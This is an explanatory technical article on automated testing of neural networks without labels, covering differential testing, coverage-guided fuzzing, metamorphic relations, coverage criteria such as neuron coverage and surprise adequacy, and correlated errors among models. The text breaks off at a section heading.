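# Coverage-guided fuzzing and gradient-based search for disagreement in neural networks

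## Background: testing networks when the right answers are unknown

Coverage-guided fuzzing and gradient-based disagreement search are two ways to test a neural network automatically, without a person first supplying the right answer for each test. Both start with ordinary inputs, such as photographs, and alter them. A disagreement search alters an input until networks built for the same job give different answers. A coverage-guided fuzzer makes random alterations and keeps those that produce internal activity no earlier test produced. Engineers had long tested compilers and file parsers in similar ways. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapted disagreement testing to neural networks and added a measure of coverage. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to them.

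### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a long numerical formula arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of labelled handwritten digits, the list holds the brightness of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function. With the common choice of function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, a neuron computes

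a = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the weights and b the constant. The result a is the neuron's activation, and it becomes part of the input to the next layer. The last layer of a classifier gives one number per class, scaled so that they sum to 1. People read these as class probabilities and take the largest as the network's answer.

Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error on labelled examples. No programmer writes a rule such as "a closed loop on top of a stroke means 9", so there is no such rule to inspect afterwards. The networks that Pei and colleagues tested ranged from a small digit reader with 52 neurons to the photograph classifier ResNet50, with 94,059.

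### Accuracy and rare inputs

Developers normally test a trained network on labelled data held back from training and report the share it gets right. LeNet-5, one of the digit readers in DeepXplore's experiments, scored 98.96% on MNIST's 10,000 test images. That figure is a good estimate of how often the network is right on similar images, but a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose one image in 100,000 has a peculiarity that always makes the network fail. A random test set of 10,000 images then has about a 90% chance of containing no such image, and the flaw lowers overall accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. At the same rate, a network processing 30 camera frames a second would encounter such an image about once an hour on average.

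In an example from Pei and colleagues, a steering network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly turned left on one image of a road, but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image. Odena and Goodfellow made the same point with a digit classifier that they trained using a deliberately badly written loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces). The classifier reached 98% validation accuracy and no image in MNIST triggered a numerical error, but their fuzzer quickly found altered images that made the computation return "not a number".

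More labelled data would help, but labelling takes human time, and some labels are hard to get at all. Pei and colleagues note that even a security professional will struggle to judge whether a file is malicious without running it.

### The test oracle problem

A computer can produce millions of altered inputs, but a person or program must then judge the outputs. A test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output is an error. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the difficulty of automating this rule as a bottleneck for automated testing in general. They define an oracle D as a function that takes the record *a* of a test and returns true (acceptable) or false, though it may leave some records undecided. They compare it with an imaginary oracle G that is always right. D is sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*), so that it never passes a wrong output,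 and complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*), so that it never flags a right one. Practical oracles usually lack at least one of these properties.

In ordinary programs, a crash can serve as a test oracle even when the correct output is unknown. McKeeman (1998) observes in *Differential Testing for Software* that a crash is never the right answer. Neural networks rarely fail so visibly. A digit classifier given random static returns ten probabilities, just as it does for a real digit.

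Software engineers already had two partial answers to this problem when researchers began to test networks. One is differential testing, which runs the same input through several systems meant to do the same job and treats disagreement as a sign of error. McKeeman used it on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. A generator wrote random test programs, each compiler processed them, and a compiler was suspected of having a bug if its result differed from the others'. His tests found a compiler that failed on a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros and a parser that rejected the legal expression `1==1==1`, among other bugs. The method uses computer time in place of human effort, but it misses a bug when every compiler makes the same mistake. It can also raise false alarms, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and two different results can both be correct.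 McKeeman removed some of these false alarms by running each suspicious program again with extra checks inserted and discarding any program that broke the standard.

The other answer, metamorphic testing, needs only one system. It relies on metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Barr and colleagues illustrate this with the exponential function. Since eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1, a program p that computes eˣ must satisfy p(0.3) · p(−0.3) = 1, and a tester can check this without knowing the value of e⁰·³. The check is only partial, because a broken program that returned 1 for every input would pass it. The technique dates from 1998. Its founding paper, *Metamorphic Testing* (2020 in the version now online), presents it as a way to get further use out of tests that a program has already passed, by building new tests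 from them. The paper also acknowledges the main drawback, that somebody with knowledge of the problem has to supply the relations. Some relations for images are easy to think of. For example, a photograph of a car still shows a car when it is a little darker.

### The fuzzing loop

Neither technique settles which inputs to try. Fuzzing, which means generating many altered inputs automatically and watching for failures, answers with brute force plus a filter. Two programs made the coverage-guided version popular. Zalewski (2014), in *(kind of) new tool*, announced american fuzzy lop, or AFL, to a security mailing list. The compiler project LLVM distributes the other, libFuzzer. Details differ, but both run roughly this loop:

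1. Start with a corpus, a collection of sample inputs (the seeds).
2. Pick an input from the corpus and mutate it, for instance by flipping bits, adding small integers to some bytes or splicing two files together.
3. Run the program on the result. Extra instructions, which the compiler has inserted beforehand, record which parts of the code ran.
4. If the program crashed or hung, save the input as a bug report.
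5. If the run reached code that no earlier input reached, add the input to the corpus. Otherwise throw it away.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 is the main reason coverage-guided fuzzing works. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation illustrates this with a toy program that checks its input one character at a time and crashes only if the input begins with "HI!". Blind guessing has to hit one combination of three bytes out of 256³, about 16.8 million. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the characters one by one. An input that starts with "H" reaches a new line of code, so the fuzzer keeps it in the corpus, and mutating it can then produce an input that starts with "HI". In the sample log, the fuzzer reports new coverage at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the program crashes soon after.

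In his blog post *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski describes giving AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and a program that reads JPEG images. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had produced a valid, blank JPEG by reaching a little more of the program's code at a time. Zalewski also notes that this method fails when a program compares a long password in a single operation, because a guess with half the letters right reaches no more code than a guess with none, so coverage gives the fuzzer no sign of progress.

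How much coverage guidance helps depends on what the fuzzer counts as new and on the input it starts from. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a copy of Zalewski's description of the tool, compares several settings on the utility GNU patch, starting from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 265 edges, which are jumps from one block of code to another. Keeping inputs that reached new blocks raised this to 1,130, keeping those that took new edges raised it to 2,070, and AFL's full rule, which also tracks roughly how often each edge runs, raised it to 2,597. In another experiment, the fuzzer started from a valid patch file and made only simple sequential edits, and the gap was much narrower, with 1,409 edges for blind fuzzing and 2,040 for AFL. Tests of neural networks nearly always start from valid inputs, so the second comparison is more relevant to them.

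The fuzzing loop can also use oracles other than crashes. In *american fuzzy lop*, the tool's manual, Zalewski suggests making a program abort whenever two arithmetic libraries give different outputs for the same input. This adds differential testing to a fuzzer with only a few extra lines of code.

### Why code coverage fails on networks

AFL works poorly on neural networks. Odena and Goodfellow explain that the underlying software is mostly a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. It may contain plenty of branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which is the same for every input. The software therefore runs nearly the same instructions for a picture of a 3 as for a picture of an 8, so step 5 of the loop would discard almost every input.

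Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, and measured the share of lines of Python code that executed. It was 100% for all fifteen. They also computed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. With a threshold of 0.75 and activations rescaled where necessary to run from 0 to 1, the highest neuron coverage was 33.1%, for one of the digit-recognition networks. Coverage was between 2.5% and 3.9% for the driving networks and 0.3% for ResNet50.

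Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure of how thorough a test is than line coverage. Their experiment does show that line coverage is useless here, because it reaches its maximum almost as soon as testing starts. Line coverage is also an easy baseline to beat, since the arithmetic happens in compiled libraries rather than in the Python code being measured. Neuron coverage leaves more room for improvement, but the experiment did not look at errors, so it doesn't show whether neuron coverage is related to them.

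### Gradients and adversarial examples

Networks are easier to test than ordinary programs in one respect, because calculus applies to them. The input gradient is the direction in which a small change of the input most increases a chosen output. For a neuron that computes y = f(θ, x), with weights θ and input x, it is ∇ₓf(θ, x), a list with one entry per input number. The chain rule gives this gradient by working back, layer by layer, from the neuron to the input. Training uses almost the same calculation, except that it varies the weights and holds the input fixed, rather than the reverse. For example, the neuron y = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) outputs 2 at the input (2, 1). The gradient there is (2, −3), so increasing x₁ and decreasing x₂ raises y. A step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (2.2, 0.7), where y = 3.3. A tester with access to the weights can therefore compute a useful change, whereas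 AFL has to find one by trial and error. The calculation is also fast. Pei and colleagues put a prediction plus a gradient for VGG-16, a large image classifier of the time, at about 120 milliseconds on one graphics card, compared with up to seven days to train it.

Before 2017, the best-known use of input gradients was to make adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly on purpose so that the model's answer becomes wrong. A change too small for a person to see can flip the answer of an image classifier with excellent test accuracy. Keeping the change small also provides the oracle. If nobody can see a difference, the right answer cannot have changed, so the old label still applies and any new answer is an error. This is in effect a metamorphic relation, but it limits the search to small changes. Pei and colleagues object that a visible change, such as different lighting or dirt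 on the lens, would require a person to check the image again, and such changes occur every day with real cameras.

### The parts of a testing tool

Testing networks this way requires an error signal, a measure of novelty, a way to change inputs and a limit on those changes. The older methods had most of these parts, in different combinations.

| Method | Error signal | Measure of novelty | Way to change inputs | Limit on the changes |
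|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL on a file parser | Crash or hang | New edge in the code, or a new range of counts for an old one | Bit flips, small arithmetic, splicing | Almost none |
| McKeeman's compiler tests | Compilers disagree | None | Random programs from a grammar, with random edits | For comparing results, the program must obey the C standard |
| Adversarial examples | Answer differs from the known label | None | Steps along the input gradient | Change too small to see |

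The last column is a bigger problem for networks than for parsers. A file parser should handle any string of bytes without crashing, so AFL can change its inputs freely and every crash is still a bug. But if a tool alters an image of a digit until it no longer resembles any digit, the image has no right answer, and a disagreement between two classifiers about it is not evidence of a bug. The altered image has to remain a valid input, meaning that it still belongs to the task and has a right answer, and no simple check on the pixels can guarantee that.

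## What counts as an error when nothing is labelled

Without labels, a tester doesn't have the right answers, so the tools check a network's output against one of four other things: another network's output, the same network's output on a slightly different input, the output of a quantized copy (one that stores its numbers with fewer bits), or a rule that every output should satisfy. A failed check often doesn't prove that the network is wrong.

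### What each signal proves

A violated rule is the easiest signal to interpret. The "not a number" outputs that Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzer found are wrong whatever the input shows, so the tester needs neither a label nor a second network. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the check is complete because it never flags a right answer. It is far from sound, because a network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 normally outputs finite probabilities, which pass the check.

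Disagreement between separately trained networks can catch that sort of mistake. Pei and colleagues start DeepXplore from seeds on which all the networks agree. If the networks then differ on an altered input that has exactly one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so we can detect an error without knowing the right answer.

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one network. It uses the same rule as adversarial examples, that a change too small to see should not change the network's answer, but it does so without a label. A changed answer therefore shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong. The wrong one may be the original, as when a network misreads a 7 as a 1 and then reads the altered 7 correctly. DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer, and DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks, extend this rule to visible changes such as small rotations.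 In each case, the evidence is only as strong as the assumption that the change should not affect the answer.

Comparing a network with its quantized copy shows only where quantization changed the network's behaviour. Those changes matter to a developer who tested the original and plans to ship the copy, but a disagreement doesn't prove that the copy is worse. If the original is right on 98% of inputs and the copy disagrees with it on 1%, the copy's accuracy could be anywhere from 97% to 99%. The comparison can't detect mistakes that the copy inherits unchanged.

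### Which network is wrong

Starting from 2,000 seeds, Pei and colleagues found 1,996 difference-inducing inputs for the photograph classifier ResNet50, and they call these erroneous behaviours. Each input shows that at least one of the three photograph classifiers being compared is wrong, but that one may not be ResNet50. Similarly, if three digit classifiers output 4, 4 and 9, the third could be wrong, the first two could be wrong, or the digit could be a 7 and all three could be wrong.

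Pei and colleagues label new training data by majority vote, and they state their assumption that the majority's answer is more likely to be correct. They added 100 generated digit images, labelled this way, to the 60,000 in the training set and retrained three networks. Average accuracy improved by 1–3% more than it did with the same number of adversarial or randomly selected images. The voted labels were therefore good enough to be useful, but the experiment didn't measure how many were right.

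There is a reason to expect less from a vote here than usual. Take three networks with independent errors, each right with probability p, on a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a file is malicious. The probability of a 2–1 split with the majority right is 3p²(1 − p), and with the majority wrong it is 3p(1 − p)². Given that the networks have split, the majority is therefore right with probability

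3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p.

For inputs found by a disagreement search, a vote among three networks is no better than the output of one. Most of the benefit of voting comes from inputs on which all three agree, and the search discards those.

The three predictions in DeepXplore's vote are not independent, because its search pushes one network away from the original prediction while pushing the others to keep it. The majority therefore usually repeats the prediction that all the networks made for the seed. That prediction is right only if the networks classified the seed correctly and the alteration did not change the true class. If they all misclassified the seed, the network whose prediction changes may be correct, but the vote will count it as wrong.

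### Inputs without a single right answer

The argument from disagreement also fails when two answers are both acceptable. Some handwritten digits could be a 4 or a 9, and people would disagree about them too. A photograph of a dog on a sofa may have one official label even though two would be reasonable. Disagreement searches are likely to find ambiguous cases because they look for inputs between two networks' decision boundaries, the borders at which each network's answer changes. If the networks have learned the task well, those boundaries run through the ambiguous images.

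Invariance tests have a related problem because a change can alter the true answer. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the network should change its answer. Guo and colleagues avoid this by keeping their changes tiny. They looked at all 366 images that DLFuzz generated in their experiments and found none whose content had changed.

For some kinds of data, though not photographs, a tester can make large changes and know that the correct answer stays the same. When DeepXplore alters an Android app to test malware detectors, it only adds entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, and does not change the code. A malicious app therefore keeps its malicious code, and a detector that starts to classify it as harmless has made a mistake.

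### DeepTest and the tolerance for steering angles

A steering network has no single right answer on any image, because a car can safely follow slightly different angles. To allow for this, DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) alters a road photograph, for example by blurring it, tilting it or adding fog, and checks whether the steering angle stays about the same. Tian, Jana and colleagues tested it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that had placed well in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity.

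The strictest metamorphic relation would be θₜ = θₒ, where θₒ is the network's angle for the original image and θₜ its angle for the altered one. This is too strict for a continuous output. Almost any change to the pixels moves a real-valued output a little, so nearly every altered image would count as an error. Tian and colleagues use this relation instead:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human label for the original image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, the average of (θ̂ − θₒ)². The parameter λ sets the tolerance. DeepTest still needs a human label for each original image, but it reuses that label for every altered version.

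The tolerance is generous. Tian and colleagues scale the angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the largest angle in the data, and they measured an MSE of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. With λ = 5, which they use for their main results, Rambo can miss the label by √(5 × 0.05) = 0.5, or 12.5 degrees. If the human driver steered 10 degrees to the left, Rambo could steer 2 degrees to the right and still pass. The test is easier for less accurate networks, so Epoch can miss by √(5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.71, or nearly 18 degrees.

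The relation also doesn't compare the network's two answers with each other. Rambo could pass even if its angle changed by 25 degrees between the original and the altered image, from one edge of the tolerance to the other. A network that gives the same angle for both images fails if that angle is too far from the label, even though the fog didn't cause the error.

The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ, and there is no principled way to choose its value. For images with added rain, DeepTest reported 6,133 errors across the three networks at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10.

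Large rotations raise a separate problem because they may change the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues handle this by filtering the simple transformations (blurring, rotation, brightness and so on). They drop any transformation for which the network's average error on the altered images differs too much from its average error on the originals. This removes transformations that change the correct angle, but it would also remove one that leaves the correct angle unchanged and makes the network fail on most images, which is the kind of failure a tester would most like to know about.

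At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Tian and colleagues checked them by eye, which they admit is subjective, and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms, but 4,112 of the reports come from Rambo on foggy images. Among the simple transformations, 27 of 330 reports (8%) were false alarms. The check covered only what DeepTest had flagged, so it gives no estimate of the errors missed because of the tolerance.

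### Errors that every network makes

Like McKeeman's compiler tests, a disagreement search misses any mistake that all the systems share. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely because most networks are "independently constructed and trained". They don't measure how likely it is, and their own networks were not very independent. The three networks for reading digits belong to one family of designs and were trained on the same 60,000 images. The three driving networks are variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 and also share their training data.

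If networks made errors independently, shared errors would hardly matter. Three networks that are each 95% accurate would all be wrong on 0.05³ = 0.0125% of inputs, or one in 8,000, while at least one would be wrong on 14.3%. Comparing their answers would therefore miss fewer than one in a thousand of the inputs that at least one network gets wrong.

Correlation changes this quickly. How quickly depends on why the errors are correlated, and two papers on language models offer simple formulas. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, lets the difficulty of questions vary smoothly. For models of accuracy a whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ, set k = 1/ρ − 1. The probability that three models are all wrong is then

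(1 − a)k/k × [(1 − a)k + 1]/(k + 1) × [(1 − a)k + 2]/(k + 2).

With a = 0.95 and ρ = 0.2, k is 4 and the result is 0.2/4 × 1.2/5 × 2.2/6 = 0.44%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, considers a more extreme case, with a fraction π of questions that every model gets wrong. On the rest, the models err independently, each with probability α₀. All three are wrong with probability π + (1 − π)α₀³. An accuracy of 95% and a correlation of 0.2 correspond to π = 1.04% and α₀ = 4%, which gives 1.05%.

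| Correlation between two models' errors | All three wrong, difficulty varies smoothly (Liu) | All three wrong, some questions defeat every model (Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125% | 0.0125% |
| 0.2 | 0.44% | 1.05% |
| 0.5 | 1.79% | 2.57% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

The two columns differ even though each model's accuracy and each pair's correlation are the same in both. Chen proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. In the last column, when the correlation is 0.2, all three models are wrong on 8% of the inputs where at least one is wrong. When the correlation is 0.5, they are all wrong on 26% of such inputs.

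Comparing models can reveal an error even when all of them are wrong, as long as their answers differ. For example, three models reading the same digit can give three different wrong answers. On a task with only two answers, such as malware detection, models that are all wrong about an input always agree, so comparison misses the error. For tasks in between, one has to measure how often wrong answers coincide.

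### Measured agreement between wrong models

The largest measurements come from language models, because many of them have answered the same public sets of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains that raw agreement is a poor measure because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models with 95% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of questions. If the observed figure is 95%, the excess is 4.5 points out of a possible 9.5, which gives a score of 0.47, where 0 means independence. Goel and colleagues refine this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and use it to find that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

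Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, look only at questions that both models in a pair get wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, against 33% if the models chose randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. So choosing three good models from three companies doesn't make their errors independent.

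Later work found correlated errors in newer models too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is 1.4 for these three models.

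Numerical outputs, which are closer to steering angles, show the same pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen models estimated unknown quantities, and any two tended to err in the same direction on the same items. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that discount extreme values. The paper notes that mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this correlation.

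These figures are for language models answering exam-like questions, so they can't be assumed to hold for small image classifiers. But they undermine the argument that training models separately is enough to make shared mistakes rare.

Shared errors hurt majority voting too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen tried all 455 trios of fifteen models and found that on a hard benchmark a vote scored 10 points lower, on average, than the trio's best member. Unequal ability explains part of that gap, since two weak models can outvote a strong one.

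Voting works better when wrong answers vary. Liu's four models never agreed on a wrong answer in 60 competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and did so on only 0.4% of a larger set of mathematics problems. On multiple-choice questions with ten options, the rate was 14.3%. Agreement on a long number is better evidence that the answer is correct than agreement on one of ten options, because there are many more possible wrong answers.

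The value of agreement therefore depends on how correlated the models' errors are. Suppose two models, each 95% accurate, agree on a question with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the shared answer is right with probability 99.7%. If the correlation is 0.56, as among the three judges, the probability is 97.0%. If their errors coincide completely, the second model adds no information and the probability is 95%.

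The same goes for a single network whose output stays the same when the input changes. A classifier that outputs "3" for every image passes every invariance test. A less extreme network can repeat a particular mistake just as consistently, because whatever it learned wrongly about the original image usually also applies to the altered one.

A tester can't even do the calculation for the two models when the inputs have been altered. The 95% accuracy comes from ordinary test data, and both the accuracy and the correlation may be different on images that a search has pushed towards the networks' decision boundaries. Measuring them on those images would require the labels that the method was meant to avoid.

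## Measuring how much of a network the tests have exercised

Since code coverage is useless on neural networks, a fuzzer needs another way to identify new inputs. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen coverage criteria based on activations. These count such different things that the same three test inputs can score 100% on one and 25% on another.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed the first criterion, neuron coverage (NC). Write N for the set of neurons, T for the set of test inputs and φ(x, n) for the activation of neuron n on input x. With a threshold t,

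NC = |{n ∈ N : φ(x, n) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|.

The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper mistakenly has "for all x" where this one has "for at least one x". Under the printed formula, a neuron would count only if it exceeded the threshold on every test input, so adding tests could never raise coverage and would often lower it. The paper's own text says "for at least one input", and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same definition.

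Neuron coverage (NC) increases with the variety of the test inputs, at least at first. In an experiment by Pei and colleagues, a single digit image activated about 84 of LeNet-5's 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. A pair of different digits therefore covers about 121 neurons (45% of the network), compared with about 94 (35%) for a pair of the same digit.

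### DeepGauge's ranges and rankings

NC treats an activation just above the threshold and one far above it as the same. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, use finer distinctions. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation, lowₙ and highₙ. They then define five measures:

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides each neuron's range [lowₙ, highₙ] into k equal sections. It is the share of all k × |N| sections that at least one test input reaches.
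- *Neuron boundary coverage* uses the two regions outside the range, below lowₙ and above highₙ. It is the share of these 2 × |N| regions that at least one test input reaches.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* is the share of neurons that go above highₙ on at least one test input.
- *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test input.
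- *Top-k neuron patterns* is a count rather than a share. Each input has a pattern, the list of the k most active neurons in every layer, and the measure is the number of different patterns.

For example, a layer could have two neurons, each with a training range of [0, 1]. Test input A gives activations of (0.1, 0.9), B gives (0.3, 0.8) and C gives (1.2, 0.6).

| Criterion | After A | After A and B | After A, B and C |
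|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| k-multisection, k = 4 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Boundary | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Strong activation | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Top-1 coverage | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

For k-multisection coverage, the sections are 0–0.25, 0.25–0.5, 0.5–0.75 and 0.75–1. The first neuron reaches the lowest two (0.1 and 0.3), and its activation of 1.2 does not count because it is outside the range. The second neuron reaches the top section twice (0.9 and 0.8) and the one below it once (0.6). Of the criteria in the table, only k-multisection coverage would lead a fuzzer to keep B.

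Papers do not always use these names for the same measures, so a coverage percentage means little without its formula. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) counts a neuron as multisection covered only if the tests reach all of its sections, which would turn the 4 of 8 sections into 0 of 2 neurons. Its "neuron boundary covered" uses only the upper bound, so it is what Ma and colleagues call strong activation.

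### Thresholds and rescaling

A coverage figure also means little without the settings used to compute it. In the example, neuron coverage (NC) is 100% at any threshold below 0.9 and 50% at thresholds from 0.9 up to 1.2.

Before applying a threshold, Pei and colleagues rescale activations in layers whose output range differs from the final layer's. They compute (a − min) / (max − min), where a is the neuron's activation and min and max are the lowest and highest activations in that layer on that input. Each neuron's rescaled value therefore depends on the other neurons in its layer. For example, if three neurons output 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1, and the middle one passes a threshold of 0.25. If another input gives 0.2, 0.3 and 4.0, the middle neuron rescales to 0.03 and falls below the threshold, although its own output has not changed. Ma and colleagues object to the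 method for this reason, and also because neurons' usual ranges differ too much for a single threshold to suit them all.

Rescaling also sets the most active neuron in each layer to 1, however weak its output, unless all the outputs are equal. An input that produces 0.02 and 0.01 in the two-neuron layer counts as fully activating the first neuron. As the threshold approaches 1, only the most active neuron in each layer can pass, and NC becomes top-1 coverage.

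Leaving activations unscaled has its own problem. In a ReLU network, a developer can double all the weights and biases feeding a layer and halve the weights leading out of it. This doubles every activation in that layer without changing the network's outputs, so NC at a threshold of 0.5 may go up. Coverage measured with DeepGauge's ranges doesn't change, because the training ranges double as well.

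Coverage figures also depend on how the metric's parameters are set. Ma and colleagues measured 9.1% boundary coverage for LeNet-4 on MNIST's 10,000 test images. When they widened each neuron's range at both ends by half a standard deviation of its activations, coverage fell to 0.7%. For the same network and images, k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's range into k sections, was 70.4% with k = 1,000 and 39.7% with k = 10,000.

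The highest achievable boundary coverage may also be well below 100%. A ReLU neuron can't output less than 0, so if its lowest activation in training was 0, no test can reach the region below it. Ma and colleagues suggest that ReLU is why strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage.

### Pairs of neurons

All the criteria so far except top-k patterns score each neuron separately. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead look at how a neuron in one layer affects a neuron in the next. They adapt modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and avionics guidance uses for the most critical software. Under MC/DC, tests of the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4" must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For a > 3, two tests are enough. Both have b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 4, but only one has a > 3, so the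 decision is true in that test and false in the other.

For a network, Sun and colleagues use the sign of the sum that a neuron computes before ReLU, and count zero as positive. Sign-sign coverage is the share of pairs (p, q), with p in one layer and q in the next, for which the test suite contains two inputs that meet three conditions:

1. The sign of p differs between the two inputs.
2. Every other neuron in p's layer has the same sign on both.
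3. The sign of q differs between the two inputs.

Their paper uses a small network as an example, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The input (0.1, 0) gives sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1 in the first hidden layer, and the input (0, −1) gives −1, 2 and −1. Only the first neuron changes sign. In the next layer, the sums go from 0.8, 1.2 and −0.4 to −14, 12 and 8, so the first and third neurons change sign. These two inputs therefore cover two of the nine pairs.

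This example shows that the criterion can misidentify a cause, although it is meant to capture cause and effect. Condition 2 fixes the signs of the other neurons but not their values. The first neuron of the second hidden layer computes 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃ from the previous layer's activations. If only a₁ had changed, from 0.4 to 0, the sum would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. It fell to −14 because a₂ rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. The criterion therefore attributes to a₁ an effect that a₂ caused.

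Sun and colleagues add three related criteria that replace one or both sign changes with a change in value. The tester has to decide how large a change must be to count as significant, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

### Distance from earlier inputs

TensorFuzz stores activation vectors (lists of the activations that an input produces) instead of dividing activations into regions. For each new input, it finds the stored vector nearest to the input's own. If the Euclidean distance between the two is greater than a chosen number L, TensorFuzz counts the input as new coverage and adds it to the corpus.

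The fuzzer stores A's vector (0.1, 0.9) first. B is √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22 from A, so it is not new when L = 0.3. C is √(1.1² + 0.3²) = 1.14 from A, so it is new. With L = 0.2, B would also be new.

The right L depends on how many activations the tester includes. If each of d activations changes by 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × √d, which is 0.14 for two neurons but 1.0 for a hundred. A value of L that works for a narrow layer would make almost every input count as new in a wide one. Odena and Goodfellow leave the choice of activations to experiment. They often got good results from the logits alone, which are the class scores before the network scales them to sum to 1, or from the layer just before. A digit classifier has only ten logits, so a fuzzer that uses them mostly measures novelty in the network's output rather than in its internal activations.

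The number of stored vectors also depends on the order of the inputs. Suppose three inputs give a single neuron activations of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and L is 0.3. If they arrive in that order, the fuzzer stores 0 and 0.4. If 0.2 arrives first, it stores only 0.2, because the other two are within 0.3 of it. This hardly matters for a fuzzer, but it makes the number of stored vectors a poor score for comparing finished test suites.

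### Distance from the training data

Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compares test inputs with the training data instead of with earlier tests. A good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". In one version, the surprise of an input x is

−log[ (1/|X|) × Σᵢ K(v(x) − v(xᵢ)) ],

where X is the training set, v(x) is the vector of activations in a chosen layer, and K is a bell-shaped Gaussian function that is highest at zero. The sum runs over all training inputs xᵢ. In effect, the formula puts a small bell curve around every training vector and averages their heights at v(x). Where training vectors are dense, the average is high and the surprise is low.

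If one neuron's training activations were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, test inputs that produce activations of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 have surprise values of 1.6, 4.2 and 17.7. To turn these values into a coverage score, the tester chooses an upper limit U, splits the range from 0 to U into equal segments and reports the share of segments that the tests reach. With U = 20 and four segments, the inputs reach two segments, since 1.6 and 4.2 are both below 5. With U = 10, the third input doesn't count because 17.7 is above the limit.

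The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes another version, which uses the distance between the new input's activation vector and those of the training data. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) describes a further version that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each activation normally varies and which ones vary together. This version needs only a stored mean and covariance matrix for each class, so it doesn't have to go through the training set again for every input.

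### Whole layers

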